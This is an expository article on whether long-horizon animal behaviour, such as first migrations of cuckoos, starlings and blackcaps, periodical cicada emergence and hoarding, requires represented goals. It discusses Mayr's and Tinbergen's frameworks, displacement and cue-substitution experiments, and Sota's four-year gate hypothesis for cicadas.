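# Long-horizon animal behaviour without represented goals: migration, hibernation, hoarding and periodical life cycles

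## Acting for the future and representing it

Many animals do things whose benefit comes months or years later. Ground squirrels fatten in summer for winter, even if they have never lived through one. Jays bury food and dig it up long afterwards, some cicadas stay underground for 17 years before they breed, and young songbirds fly alone to a continent they have never seen. This behaviour looks like planning. Biologists study it under separate headings (migration, hibernation, hoarding, life history), but each raises the same question: how much of the future does the animal itself represent, and how much of the behaviour's fit to the future comes from natural selection, through the survival and breeding of the animal's ancestors?

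Nobody teaches a young common cuckoo to migrate. The female lays her egg in the nest of another species, the foster parents rear the chick, and the chick never meets its own parents. It still winters in tropical Africa, as they do. Vega, Willemoes and colleagues (2016), in *First-Time Migration in Juvenile Common Cuckoos Documented by Satellite Tracking*, put 5-gram transmitters on 13 nestlings in Finland, most of them in redstart nests and one in a great tit nest. Most of the signals stopped early, probably because the birds died. Five birds got more than 20 km from the nest. One was tracked to northwest Angola, which it reached 134 days after setting out.

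It is unlikely that parents or foster parents showed the young cuckoos the way. On average, adult cuckoos left on 11 July and headed southeast, while the young left on 14 August and headed southwest. Redstarts, their foster parents, also go southwest, but the young cuckoos apparently left before them. The evidence for the second half of the journey comes from a single bird, which flew due south from Poland, stopped in northeast Nigeria about 840 km west of where adults stop, and ended up where Scandinavian adults spend the winter.

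A bird migrating for the first time may need to know very little. *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going* (Chernetsov and Utvenko, 2025) describes the leading theory as a sequence of steps: leave at a certain age, fly on heading α for d₁ days, change to heading β for d₂ days, and so on until the programme ends, by which time the bird is in roughly the right part of Africa. Biologists call this vector navigation, or clock-and-compass. None of the steps refers to Africa or to winter. The bird needs a compass and something like a calendar, which in many species is a circannual clock.

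A circannual clock is an internal rhythm of roughly a year that continues without seasonal cues. A migratory bird kept in unchanging light and temperature still grows restless around migration season, though the date drifts somewhat from year to year.

Chernetsov and Utvenko also review evidence that some first-time migrants inherit more than a list of headings, perhaps a set of magnetic beacons that lets them check where they are along the route. A cuckoo could therefore reach Angola in at least two ways, by following headings alone or by using information closer to a location, and an observer cannot tell which it used from its arrival alone.

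### Two kinds of "why"

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew the distinction that most of this literature relies on. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August, and gave four answers:

- The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter.
- Its species' history has given it a genetic constitution that responds to the right stimuli. (The screech owl nesting next to it has no such constitution and stays put.)
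- The days had shortened past a certain length, which made the bird ready to go.
- A cold air mass with northerly winds came through that day.

Day length and the cold front are proximate causes, meaning they operate in the individual bird. The ultimate causes, winter starvation and the inherited constitution, explain why warblers have this kind of mechanism.

Winter is on Mayr's list because past winters killed the warblers that did not migrate. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* concludes that, on Mayr's account, the warbler need not have any goal, not even reproduction, for biologists to explain its migration. This leaves open whether the warbler does have a goal. The account would work equally well if the warbler dreaded the snow, because the dread plays no part in the explanation.

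Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen split the distinction into four questions, which Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, arranges in a two-by-two table. The proximate questions are how a trait develops in the individual and how its mechanism works. The evolutionary questions are what the trait's history is and how variations in it have affected fitness. For the cuckoo, the four questions are how a chick comes to have its heading, which compass and clock produce that heading, which earlier routes it evolved from, and how well birds with it have survived and bred compared with birds that had other headings.

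The last two are distinct. According to a *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, Haig argues that "proximate and ultimate" combines two contrasts, one between immediate and historical causes and one between mechanism and function. The Finnish cuckoos show why this matters. The young birds' potential crossings of the Baltic averaged 765 km, against 263 km for adults from the same northern region, and two of the young stopped transmitting on the way over. Vega and colleagues consider whether open sea might be safer from predators, but conclude that the crossings look disadvantageous. If they are right, the crossing has a history but no function. It brings no future benefit and is a by-product of a heading that works well enough overall.

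### Teleonomy

Behaviour like the cuckoo's is directed at something, but biologists have long been uneasy about how to describe this. The older word, teleology, suggested to many of them that a future end causes the steps that lead to it. Colin Pittendrigh proposed "teleonomic" as a replacement in 1958. Dresow and Love (2023) recount in *Teleonomy* that he wanted to describe end-directed systems without implying that the end is a cause. Mayr then narrowed the word to systems that run on a programme, with DNA in mind. In his view, a migrating bird acts purposefully in the same sense as a computer programmed to respond to its inputs, which he called "a purely mechanistic purposiveness". He denied that natural selection itself has any purpose. Teleonomy in this sense is apparent purposefulness that comes from a selected programme and needs no foresight.

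Dresow and Love criticise the term, arguing that Pittendrigh, Mayr and their successors all used it differently and that appealing to genetic programmes no longer settles which processes count as goal-directed. They add that the worry that prompted the term has largely gone. Philosophers since the 1970s have shown that explaining a trait by selection is a legitimate kind of teleological explanation. The trait exists now because earlier instances of it did something useful, so no cause has to come after its effect.

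A more practical difficulty for the cuckoo is that the word "teleonomic" covers too much. Mayr's programmes are not all rigid. A young cowbird, which is also reared by foster parents, seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, though it has never seen one. But a gosling inherits only a readiness to accept the first moving thing it can follow as its parent. This is imprinting, the lasting learning of a cue during a limited period early in life. Mayr attributes both behaviours to inherited programmes, and there is no obvious reason why a programme could not also build a brain that pictures outcomes and works towards them. A bird flying by a list of headings and a bird aiming at Angola would then both be teleonomic, and distinguishing them would require describing what happens inside the individual.

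### Set points, targets and benefits

*Payoff delay* is the time between an act and the benefit for which selection favoured the behaviour. A cuckoo that leaves Finland in August benefits by being alive in January and able to breed the following spring, so the delay is most of a year. A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome not yet reached, and that the animal uses to choose actions that bring the outcome about. The *represented horizon* is how far ahead those outcomes lie. It is close to the time dimension of what the biologist Michael Levin calls an agent's cognitive light cone. A behaviour can have a long payoff delay even if the animal represents no future outcome at all.

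A thermostat is the simplest case. It compares the room's temperature with a set point, say 20 degrees, and turns on the boiler when the room is colder. The cyberneticists of the 1940s, who studied self-regulating machines, often defined purposive behaviour by outward marks such as persistence, and a thermostat largely meets that standard. Whether its set point counts as a represented goal depends on how much one reads into "choose", because the device follows a fixed rule and never weighs what different actions would lead to. Either way, its represented horizon is close to zero. The owner may have installed it to keep the pipes from bursting in January, but the thermostat has no representation of January.

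A woman of 30 may be saving for retirement at 67 only because her employer deducts 5% of her pay by default, which she has never thought about. The payoff delay is 37 years and she represents none of it. Or she may have a figure in mind, £300,000, because a colleague once told her it was the right one, and she pays in more whenever she falls behind. That figure is a stored target, decades away, which guides her saving even though she may have no idea what the money is for. Or she may save because she pictures herself at 70 with no salary and rent to pay, and this is the only case of the three in which she foresees the benefit.

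Her bank statements could look the same for years in all of these cases, until something changes. If the market crashes, the default deduction stays the same, but a woman with either a figure or a picture in mind pays in more. If she learns that she will inherit a fortune, she has a reason to stop saving if she has the picture in mind, but not if she has only the figure.

The cuckoo might be like any of these savers. A list of headings corresponds to the payroll deduction, an inherited location to the £300,000, and some idea of a frozen Finland without insects to the rent. One difference is that somebody designed the pension scheme with retirement in mind, whereas selection only preserved the cuckoo lineages whose headings had worked in past winters.

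### Four tests and their limits

Animals can't tell us why they act, so researchers have to change something and see how the animals respond, as in the examples of the market crash and the inheritance. Four kinds of experiment recur in the best-studied cases.

In a *deprivation test*, the experimenter raises an animal without the experience that might have taught it the behaviour. The cuckoo's way of life is close to a natural version. Chernetsov and Utvenko describe a stricter test, on pied flycatchers that researchers had hand-fed indoors from three days of age, with no view of the sky. The researchers put the birds, none of which had ever migrated, in Emlen funnels, small cages that record which way a restless bird tries to go. In autumn 35 birds pointed south on average, with a lot of scatter. In spring, after a winter indoors, 16 birds pointed northeast.

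This is strong evidence that the birds did not learn the direction from other migrants or from the stars. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim that the behaviour is innate, because an experimenter can only remove the experiences he or she has thought of. *How not to identify innate behaviors* gives the hypothetical case of a chick whose pecking at red spots is partly due to conditioning inside the egg. An experimenter who started the deprivation at hatching would wrongly call the pecking innate. Beer (2020) records in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* that Tinbergen himself largely conceded the criticism that his early work had assumed innateness. Even a perfect deprivation test would only show where a behaviour comes from, not whether it involves a represented goal, since an animal could inherit such a goal (the cowbird seems to inherit some template of a cowbird) or learn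 a habit that represents nothing.

The *displacement test* is the main tool of migration research. The experimenter moves an animal off its route, or simulates the magnetic field of another place, and sees whether the animal corrects its course. A bird that only follows a list of headings should fly parallel to its old track and end up in the wrong place. A bird with some information about where it is and where it should be can turn back towards the route.

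An animal can correct its course without representing its destination. Thorup, Vega and colleagues (2020), in *Flying on their own wings*, found that young cuckoos displaced 1,800 km to the east on average worked their way back towards the normal route, and took this as evidence of an inherited map. But they also raise the possibility of inherited "signposts", which in sea animals seem to work as a look-up table that matches features of the magnetic field to swimming directions. An animal with such a table could get back on course without any internal state that stands for the destination. Even if the cuckoo does carry a full map with Angola marked on it as a stored target, that would not show that the bird foresees the hungry winter it is avoiding.

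A failure to correct is just as ambiguous. A hiker in fog may know which hut she is making for but have no way to fix her position, and so keep to her compass bearing even after a wrong turn has made it useless. Her track would look as inflexible as one made without a represented goal. Correction can also come late. After 500 km, the displaced young cuckoos did not yet differ significantly in direction from the undisplaced ones, so a study that stopped tracking there would have found no response.

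*Cue substitution* separates the signal an animal responds to from the benefit that normally accompanies it. Mayr's warbler responds to shortening days. Shortening the artificial day in a warm aviary full of insects gives the bird that signal without the food shortage. If it still gets ready to leave, the prospect of hunger did not trigger its preparations. A gosling that takes a person for its parent makes the same kind of mistake, and so, in a way, does a tadpole that develops legs too early. In an old experiment that Mayr quotes, even the youngest tadpoles grew legs after eating thyroid gland, at an age when they could not live on land.

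Such results show which cue the mechanism uses, but they do not rule out a represented goal, because creatures with goals also rely on cues. A driver who follows a road sign that someone has turned the wrong way still has a destination in mind. If an animal kept following a false cue after plenty of evidence that it led nowhere, that would count against a represented goal, but a single trial cannot show this.

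The *devaluation test* comes closest to testing whether an animal represents the outcome of its action. In the usual laboratory version, a rat learns to press a lever for a particular food. Later, away from the lever, the rat eats that food and the experimenter makes it ill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. If the rat presses less than rats whose food kept its value, its pressing must have depended on an internal state that represented the food and its current value. If it presses as much as before, the pressing looks like habit.

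Even a clear positive result shows only that the rat represents a pellet a few seconds away, not that any animal represents a benefit months away. In *The evolution of foresight*, Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) found no convincing evidence that animals other than humans can foresee specific future events, an ability they call mental time travel. A negative result may only mean that the animal never learned about the change. This is a serious obstacle to testing first migrations, because there is no obvious way to teach a cuckoo in Finland that Angola is no longer worth reaching. The cuckoo has never been there, and by the time it could find out, the migration being tested would be over.

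## Periodical cicadas and the seventeen-year wait

A cuckoo benefits from its first migration within a year, but a periodical cicada spends 13 or 17 years underground, sucking sap from tree roots, before it benefits from the wait.

Periodical cicadas live only in eastern North America. The University of Connecticut's *General Periodical Cicada Information* describes their life cycle, which starts when a female lays up to 600 eggs in a living twig. The eggs hatch six to ten weeks later, after the adults have died, so the young cannot learn the schedule from their parents. The young, called nymphs, drop to the ground, burrow down to a rootlet and grow through five stages, or instars. In the spring of their 13th or 17th year, when the soil 7 to 8 inches down warms to about 64°F (18°C), they climb out, shed their skins and become winged adults with a few weeks to mate.

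There are seven species, four with a 13-year cycle and three with a 17-year cycle. Biologists sort them into year classes, or broods. Simon, Cooley and colleagues (2022), in *Advances in the Evolution and Ecology of 13- and 17-Year Periodical Cicadas*, count 12 living broods of 17-year cicadas and three of 13-year cicadas, most of them containing several species that emerge together. A brood therefore emerges somewhere in most years, but a given wood usually has one mass emergence every 13 or 17 years and almost no adults in between. The difference between the two cycles appears to be genetic, because it persists where the two kinds live close together in the same climate.

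Most cicadas probably spend several years underground before they mature, but their generations overlap, so some adults appear every summer. Fewer than ten of the world's 5,000 or more cicada species are periodical, meaning that each local population matures in sync and adults are absent in most years.

The nymphs of a brood grow at different rates. The entomologist Chris Maier dug up about 100 nymphs a year for 17 years at one site in Connecticut. Although they had all hatched in the same year, he found third-instar nymphs over a span of eight years and fourth-instar nymphs over a span of ten. Simon and colleagues conclude that the fast-growing nymphs wait for the slow ones, which means something other than size must keep the fast ones from emerging early.

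### Counting the tree's years

A nymph might measure elapsed time, add up warmth, or follow the seasons of the tree it feeds on. These measures normally agree, but Karban, Black and Weinbaum (2000), in *How 17-year cicadas keep track of time*, separated them. According to Discover's *Tree-Sucking Clock-Watchers*, they dug up 15-year-old nymphs of a 17-year species, put them on the roots of peach trees in a climate-controlled room, and made the trees go through two seasonal cycles in one year. The nymphs emerged a year early, after 16 calendar years but 17 cycles of their host trees.

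In this cue substitution test, the nymphs followed the cue. Karban and colleagues concluded that cicadas time their emergence by counting their host trees' cycles, not by real time or accumulated warmth. The nymphs may detect each cycle from the burst of sugars and proteins that flows through the roots in spring.

However, the experiment covers only the end of the wait. An extra cycle after age 15 brought emergence forward by a year, but that could also happen if nymphs used some shorter, repeating count instead of counting cycles from one to 17.

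English, English and colleagues (2006) instead removed seasonal cues. Nine months before a 13-year brood was due in Arkansas, they moved 60 nymphs into chambers with constant light and temperature, where the nymphs fed on soybean plants or cedar trees. Fourteen of them emerged in May 1998, at the same time as the population they had come from. So did seven of ten nymphs on a cedar left outdoors. Most of the laboratory nymphs died, but every survivor seems to have emerged on time. The year of emergence must therefore be fixed at least nine months ahead, after which it no longer depends on the following winter and spring.

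### A check every four years

Counting to 17 in one go would be a strange ability for an insect, and counting to 13 in a sister species would be a second one. The science writer Brian Hayes pointed out in 2004 that a single shorter count could produce both, because 13 = 3 × 4 + 1 and 17 = 4 × 4 + 1. Sota (2022), in *Life-cycle control of 13- and 17-year periodical cicadas*, turned this into a proposed mechanism:

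1. A nymph in its last instar can become an adult only if it has reached a critical body weight.
2. An internal clock opens a "gate" every four years. At ages 8, 12, 16 and 20, weight makes a difference. In the years between, it makes none.
3. A nymph that is heavy enough when a gate opens commits to becoming an adult. It spends one more winter underground and emerges the next spring, at 9, 13, 17 or 21.
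4. A nymph that is too light keeps feeding until the next gate.

It works like a ferry that sails every four years. Passengers arrive at different times, but everyone who has arrived since the last sailing crosses together.

The 13- and 17-year species could then share the same clock and critical weight but differ in growth rate. Most 13-year nymphs would be heavy enough by age 12, and most 17-year nymphs only by age 16. Independent evidence supports this difference in growth, since 13-year nymphs develop faster than 17-year nymphs in similar climates and the adults end up about the same size.

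Rearing cicadas to test this would take decades, so Namiho Saito, Sota and colleagues sampled wild broods, which are at different ages in any given year. In the autumns of 2019 to 2022, they dug up 1,395 nymphs of two 17-year species, aged 11 to 16 years, at seven sites (Kyoto University, *17 年ゼミはどう羽化のタイミングを決めているのか*, 2025). A nymph's eyes turn from white to red by the autumn before it emerges, so eye colour shows whether it has committed to emerging the following year.

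| Age in autumn | Nymphs with red eyes |
|---|---|
| 11, 13, 14 and 15 | 4 of 666 (0.6%) |
| 12 | 37 of 311 (12%) |
| 16 | 97% |

The red-eyed 12-year-old nymphs were heavier on average than the white-eyed ones. But at ages 13, 14 and 15, even heavy nymphs almost always had white eyes. This is the strongest evidence for a gate, because if weight alone triggered the change, red eyes should have become steadily more common between ages 12 and 16.

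The team attributed the four exceptions to errors in the clock. That is possible, but the same explanation could account for almost any small number of exceptions. The study also compared different nymphs in different places rather than following the same ones over time, and it provides no direct evidence about the gates at 8 and 20 or about 13-year cicadas.

Gene activity in the nymphs helps to explain the extra year. Genes directly involved in the final moult became active only after the last winter, in nymphs about to emerge. A nymph apparently commits by autumn to emerging the next spring, then lies dormant until the soil warms. Nymphs that passed the critical weight years apart can therefore come up within days of each other. This also fits the results from the Arkansas nymphs, which may already have been committed to emerging when English and colleagues moved them.

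Nobody has found the four-year clock. Sota suggests that chemical marks on the DNA might change once a year through four states and then return to the first, with the gate open in the fourth. No one has observed such a cycle in a cicada, and in Kyoto University's *Making the weight in four years* he calls the clock the "most enigmatic and challenging component" of the hypothesis. He also considers a version without a clock, in which each instar lasts an inherited number of years. A 17-year cicada would spend four years in the first two instars together, four in each of the other three, and then a final year. This version is harder to believe because Maier's nymphs spent such different lengths of time in each instar, but Sota does not rule it out.

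### Coming up in the wrong year

Some cicadas, known as stragglers, emerge in a different year from the rest of their brood. The entomologist Gene Kritsky reviewed 839 records of Ohio emergences from 1804 to 1995 and classed 22 as four years early and seven as one year late. Small emergences easily go unnoticed, so the true rate may differ. Individual stragglers have emerged up to six years early and up to seven years late, but according to Sota's review, off-schedule emergences large enough for the males to form a chorus happen only four years early or four years late.

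Bennett-Steele (2026), in *Oklahoma will see 17-year cicadas in 2030*, reports another early emergence in May 2026, when some of Oklahoma's Brood II appeared four years ahead of time, probably because of weather patterns. On Sota's account, good growing conditions would cause early emergence by helping more nymphs pass the critical weight by age 12.

Four-year stragglers are weaker support for the gate hypothesis than they seem, because Sota developed it partly to explain them. The red-eyed 12-year-old nymphs are stronger evidence, because he predicted them before the team published its counts. One-year stragglers don't fit the hypothesis unless the cicadas' internal clock is sometimes wrong.

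Most stragglers, the cicadas that emerge off schedule, do not survive to reproduce, but early emergence can occasionally succeed. Cooley, Arguedas and colleagues (2018), in *The periodical cicada four-year acceleration hypothesis revisited*, argue that new broods form when part of a population shifts its emergence by one or four years and then keeps to the new schedule.

### Safety in numbers

Periodical cicadas are harmless and easy to catch, and almost any predator will eat them. But so many emerge at once, up to 1.5 million per acre, that predators cannot eat them all. Ecologists call this defence predator satiation.

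As an invented example, suppose the birds and other predators in a wood can eat 50,000 cicadas in a season. If a million cicadas emerge, each has a 95% chance of escaping them. If 100,000 emerge, the chance falls to 50%. If only 1,000 stragglers emerge, the predators eat them all. An individual cicada may behave identically in each case, but its survival depends on how many others have a timing mechanism that brings them out in the same year.

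The example is too simple at the low end, because predators also have to find their prey. Toivonen and Fromhage (2020), in *Hybridization selects for prime‐numbered life cycles in Magicicada*, use a standard equation in which predators remove cicadas at the rate

apn / (1 + ahn)

where n is the density of cicadas, p the density of predators, a how readily a predator attacks, and h the time it needs to deal with each catch. When cicadas are very common, this approaches p/h, a fixed number, as in the example. When they are rare, it is close to apn, a fixed share of whatever is there. A few stragglers may therefore get through, but their risk is still the highest that any cicada faces.

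Karban's (1982) field study, *Increased Reproductive Success at High Densities and Predator Satiation For Periodical Cicadas*, found that the number of offspring per adult rose with density over the whole range he encountered. Predator satiation could explain this, but so could easier mating, more eggs per female, or adults moving to crowded sites. Large numbers are not always enough, though. Biologists in Iowa tried to relocate cicadas in bulk and failed, according to the University of Iowa's *Iowa biologists find the insects cannot recover when old-growth forests are removed*.

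If predator satiation works as ecologists think, it explains why a brood emerges together, since the cicadas that came up alone in each generation left few descendants. It does not explain why the interval is 13 or 17 years, because any long interval shared by the whole brood would produce more cicadas at once than predators could eat.

### Do the prime numbers matter?

Both 13 and 17 are prime, and there are many theories about why. One is that prime-numbered cycles help cicadas avoid predators whose own numbers rise and fall. Stephen Jay Gould argued, as summarised in *A Model Analyzing Life Cycle of Periodical Cicadas*, that a 12-year cicada could keep meeting predators with cycles of 2, 3, 4 or 6 years, while one with a prime-numbered cycle would rarely coincide with any of them. In the simulation in *The emergence of prime numbers as the result of evolutionary strategy*, prime cycles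 evolve through mutation and selection.

The other main idea is that prime cycles reduce interbreeding. If cicadas with different cycles mate, their offspring may have an intermediate cycle, emerge with too few companions and get eaten. Cycles that seldom coincide would then do better. Toivonen and Fromhage simulated 11 local populations, with cycles from 10 to 20 years, and let some adults migrate between them. Prime cycles had an advantage if all populations started at age zero. With random starting ages, prime cycles coincided with other cycles as often as non-prime ones did.

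Cycles of 12 and 18 years that start together meet every 36 years, while cycles of 13 and 17 years meet only every 221. But if the starting years are random, the 12- and 18-year cicadas have only a one in six chance of ever meeting. Averaged over all possible starts, they meet once in 216 years (12 × 18) and the 13- and 17-year cicadas once in 221 (13 × 17), so being prime makes almost no difference. The same reasoning weakens the predator argument, since a 12-year cicada that started in the right year would miss every peak of a predator whose numbers peak exactly every 4 years.

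Toivonen and Fromhage found that prime-numbered cycles regain their advantage if something occasionally synchronises enough of the populations, such as a run of harsh years that delays every emergence. This could have happened during the ice ages. But Simon and colleagues object that more than a century of mapped records shows none of the intermediate cycles that interbreeding should produce, and they see no genetic evidence of the hybridisation the theory requires.

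The cicadas' two cycle lengths, 13 and 17 years, may both be prime by chance. Eight of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 are prime, so two different lengths picked at random from that range would both be prime about 15% of the time.

The gate hypothesis makes chance even more plausible. If cicadas can emerge only at 9, 13, 17 or 21 years, there can be no 14-, 15- or 16-year species. We still need to explain why the gates are four years apart and why most nymphs pass the third or the fourth. Simon and colleagues suggest that a four-year wait gives slow nymphs time to catch up, so that enough emerge together to swamp the predators. Climate could affect which gate most nymphs pass. In a cooler period, a modest slowing of growth would make more nymphs miss the gate at age 12, turning a 13-year population into a 17-year one.

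Selection for primes could still have favoured 13 and 17 over 9 and 21, so the older models could still explain part of the pattern. But they don't explain the two other known periodical cicadas, one in India with a 4-year cycle and one in Fiji with an 8-year cycle. Both cycle lengths are multiples of four, so neither is prime.

### What a nymph has to keep track of

A long wait does not by itself show foresight. The fungus *Massospora cicadina* has no nervous system, yet its spores must survive in the soil from one emergence of periodical cicadas to the next, because it infects only these insects and does so as they dig their way out of the ground.

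A cicada nymph does more than a spore. It has to register the yearly change in the sap and its own weight, and store a count, but all of this information is about the present and the past. If Sota is right about a four-state cycle, the count never reaches 17. The counter would be in the same state at age 12 as at age 16, and whether the nymph left would depend on its weight. No part of the mechanism would have to represent year 17, even though the cicada doesn't reproduce until then.

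In the autumn, while still underground, the red-eyed nymph has already increased the activity of genes for light-sensitive proteins that it will use the following spring. This looks more like preparation, but it need not mean that the nymph expects daylight, since a human foetus also grows eyes in the dark and nobody thinks it expects daylight.

The nymph also doesn't need to represent predators or the crowd that will protect it. It emerges with its neighbours because they inherited similar gates and feed on trees that go through the same seasons. Stragglers emerge even when few others do. This doesn't prove that nymphs have no goal, since a nymph underground may be unable to tell how many others are coming, but the results of the timing experiments can be explained without one.

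Even a nymph's last walk to a tree can be guided by a cue that is present at the time. In *Emergent Periodical Cicada Nymphs Use Skototaxis to Navigate to Trees*, Weiss, Menke and colleagues (2026) found that newly emerged nymphs headed almost straight for isolated trees, while nymphs that the researchers had temporarily blinded wandered and rarely reached them. Indoors, the nymphs walked towards dark objects. In a wood, a nymph that walks towards a dark shape will usually reach a trunk where it can moult, whether or not it has any idea that mates will be singing there a week later.

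## First migrations of songbirds and monarch butterflies

The dark shape of a tree is enough to guide a cicada nymph on its short last walk, but a young songbird on its first autumn migration may have to travel thousands of kilometres to a place it has never sensed. If the bird uses vector navigation, it doesn't need to have sensed its destination, because it only has to follow an inherited list of headings.

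Suppose a bird starts at a place S, flies for d₁ days on heading α and then for d₂ days on heading β, and covers v kilometres a day. It ends up at

E = S + v·d₁·u(α) + v·d₂·u(β)

where u(α) is a step of one kilometre in direction α. The winter range appears nowhere on the right-hand side. It is simply where the sum comes out for a bird that started in the right place and met no accidents. If a storm carries the bird 600 km to the southeast, and it carries on as before, it will spend the winter 600 km southeast of where it should be.

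Small errors matter less. Suppose a bird makes 40 flights of 100 km and drifts about 30 km to one side or the other at random on each. The errors partly cancel, so after 4,000 km the bird is typically about 190 km off course (30 × √40). That is accurate enough to reach a winter range the size of a country, but not to find a particular wood. Errors that always go the same way don't cancel, so an inherited heading that is 5° out would put the bird about 350 km off course over the same distance.

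### Starlings by aeroplane

Between 1948 and 1957, the Dutch ornithologist A. C. Perdeck ran the largest displacement test ever done on migrating birds. He had migrating starlings caught on the Dutch coast, ringed, and flown to Basel, Zürich and Geneva. The birds were 11,247 juveniles on their first migration and 3,588 adults. Starlings that pass through the Netherlands in autumn normally winter in northern France, southern England and nearby areas. People later reported finding 258 of the juveniles and 101 of the adults. The adults had gone northwest, towards their usual winter range, while the juveniles had continued southwest and ended up in southern France and Spain.

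For decades, another possible explanation for the juveniles' behaviour was that they had joined local flocks in Switzerland and followed them. Starlings are sociable, and many populations migrate southwest. Perdeck knew of this possibility but had no reliable data on the local birds. Pot, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations*, found such data in the archives, including 1,500 recoveries stored on punched cards. In the table, 180° is due south and 270° due west.

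| Starlings | Mean direction | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Juveniles released in the Netherlands | 220° | 100 |
| Juveniles moved to Switzerland, found in winter | 237° | 64 |
| Adults moved to Switzerland, found in autumn | 211° | 12 |
| Adults moved to Switzerland, found in winter | 293° | 12 |
| Local birds ringed in Switzerland in autumn | 215° | 34 |

The displaced juveniles flew further west than the local starlings. Many of the local birds crossed the Mediterranean to North Africa, but none of the displaced juveniles turned up there. Perdeck had released some of the juveniles with an equal number of adults, which made no detectable difference to the juveniles' direction. He also moved 2,703 juveniles to Barcelona, where the local starlings seem to stay for the winter, but the young Dutch birds continued southwest. Pot and colleagues accept that the juveniles may have joined local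 flocks for a while, but copying local birds cannot explain where they went.

The juveniles didn't keep exactly to their old heading, though. They flew 17° further west than the young birds released in the Netherlands, which turned them towards their normal winter range but not nearly enough to get them there. Pot and colleagues think the North Sea coast had guided the Dutch birds, which is plausible but hard to check. The juveniles also may not have inherited their whole heading, because they were already migrating when Perdeck's team caught them and could have learned something on the way.

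An adult starling that turns northwest from Switzerland, where it has probably never been, must have some internal state that stands for its old winter range and must use it to choose a direction. This is a learned, represented goal with a horizon of perhaps several weeks. Nothing about the experiment suggests that the starling also thinks about frost or food. The adults took a while to act on the goal, since those found in autumn had continued southwest, like the juveniles.

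Later experiments found a similar difference between young and experienced birds. Chernetsov and Utvenko describe one in which Kasper Thorup and colleagues moved white-crowned sparrows 3,700 km, from Washington State to New Jersey, and followed them by radio from small aircraft. Eight adults headed west-southwest on average, back across the continent, while nine juveniles headed almost due south, as they would have done at home. Streaked shearwaters in Japan show the same difference without being moved. These seabirds avoid flying over land, and the adults go round the island of Honshu on their way to the southwestern Pacific, but the juveniles fly straight across the island and its mountains.

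But experienced birds do not always correct for displacement. In the 1940s, a researcher moved 507 hooded crows 750 km west during spring migration, and neither the adults nor the young corrected for it. Kishkinev, Heyers and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced migratory songbirds do not display goal-ward orientation after release*, moved 50 white-throated sparrows that had migrated before 2,200 km from Ontario to Saskatchewan. The 33 that left during the study flew roughly north, as they would have done in Ontario, although their breeding grounds now lay to the east. However, the receivers were all within 14 km of the release site, and Perdeck's adult starlings would probably not have shown correction over so short a distance either.

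### Inherited headings

To study the migratory programme without displacing the birds, Eberhard Gwinner and Wolfgang Wiltschko hand-reared garden warblers in Germany and tested them in circular cages through the autumn. Although the warblers had not travelled, the direction in which they tried to leave changed during the season from southwest to a more easterly course, roughly as it does for wild garden warblers on their way to tropical Africa. Their circannual clock apparently controlled the timing of the change.

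The Danish ornithologist Jørgen Rabøl has disputed this reading. Gwinner and Wiltschko proposed that migrants from Europe turn just beyond the Sahara, but later field records suggest that most turn well past it, along the Gulf of Guinea. If that's right, the caged birds still turned without going anywhere, but the timing of their turn matches the real route less closely.

Cross-breeding shows that such headings have a genetic basis. Blackcaps from western Germany migrate southwest, and blackcaps from eastern Austria migrate southeast. Andreas Helbig crossed the two and hand-raised the young, which chose a direction in between. In other crosses, the young were also intermediate in how long they stayed restless in autumn. Birds seemed to inherit heading and duration as quantities that blend, much like wing length.

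One subspecies of willow warbler breeds in southern Scandinavia and flies southwest to western Africa, while another breeds further north and flies south-southeast to eastern Africa. They interbreed in central Sweden, and each hybrid takes roughly one parental route or the other rather than one in between. Two stretches of DNA largely determine which route it takes, and one of them can suppress the effect of the other.

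Neither result settles whether the genes specify a heading or a destination, because a hybrid blackcap would fly south if it inherited a blend of its parents' headings or of their destinations. The crosses do show that young birds can inherit differences in direction from their parents, even when they have had no other bird to follow.

A spring experiment separates heading from destination better. Wynn, Leberecht and colleagues (*Naive songbirds show seasonally appropriate spring orientation in the laboratory*, 2023) caught young blackcaps near Oldenburg in northern Germany in August, almost certainly before they had started migrating, and kept them indoors until spring. Of 52 birds, 24 were active and consistent enough to analyse. These pointed northeast on average, at 35°, but varied widely. Ringed wild blackcaps from the area return in spring on a course of about 20°, well within the margin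 of error.

These blackcaps were already home in Oldenburg, and the northeasterly heading would have taken them away from it. Birds trying to return to their birthplace would have had no reason to leave. The simplest explanation is that they had inherited a direction for spring as well as for autumn, and began to follow the spring one when the season changed. They might have had a destination in mind and failed to notice, in a shielded room, that they had reached it, but that isn't needed to explain the results.

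### Young birds that find their way back

A timetable alone is unreliable because migrating birds stop to eat. Caged warblers that get plenty of food after a fast, as a bird would at an oasis, become less restless for a while. In experiments, these breaks took up 25–30% of the autumn season, but the season did not get correspondingly longer. A wild bird that spent this much time feeding and still stopped on schedule could end its migration in the middle of the Sahara. Crosswinds can also push birds off course, so selection should favour young birds with some way of checking where they are.

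The best evidence that some first-time migrants have a represented goal comes from young cuckoos that Thorup and colleagues moved 1,800 km east, from the Baltic coast to Kazan. Young cuckoos released on the coast flew almost due south, on a mean bearing of 178.5° to the last point recorded. The displaced young flew on a bearing of 202.7°, which took them back towards the normal route. They ended up about 11° of longitude further west, relative to their starting point, than the undisplaced birds.

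These are averages over eight displaced birds and four undisplaced ones, and the individuals varied widely. One bird fully corrected for the displacement, while another wintered 2,500 km northeast of the nearest undisplaced bird. Four of the eight tracks stopped in September, before those birds could have finished correcting, so the average may understate how well young cuckoos can correct. But Thorup and colleagues concede that cuckoos native to the Kazan area may well fly a similar route, and that the displaced birds might have travelled with them. They consider this unlikely because cuckoos seem to migrate alone.

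The researchers also mention an explanation that needs no inherited map. The cuckoos had already begun to migrate when they were caught, so they may have learned something about the Baltic coast. If a bird headed partly back towards that coast while also following its inherited direction, its path would look like partial correction.

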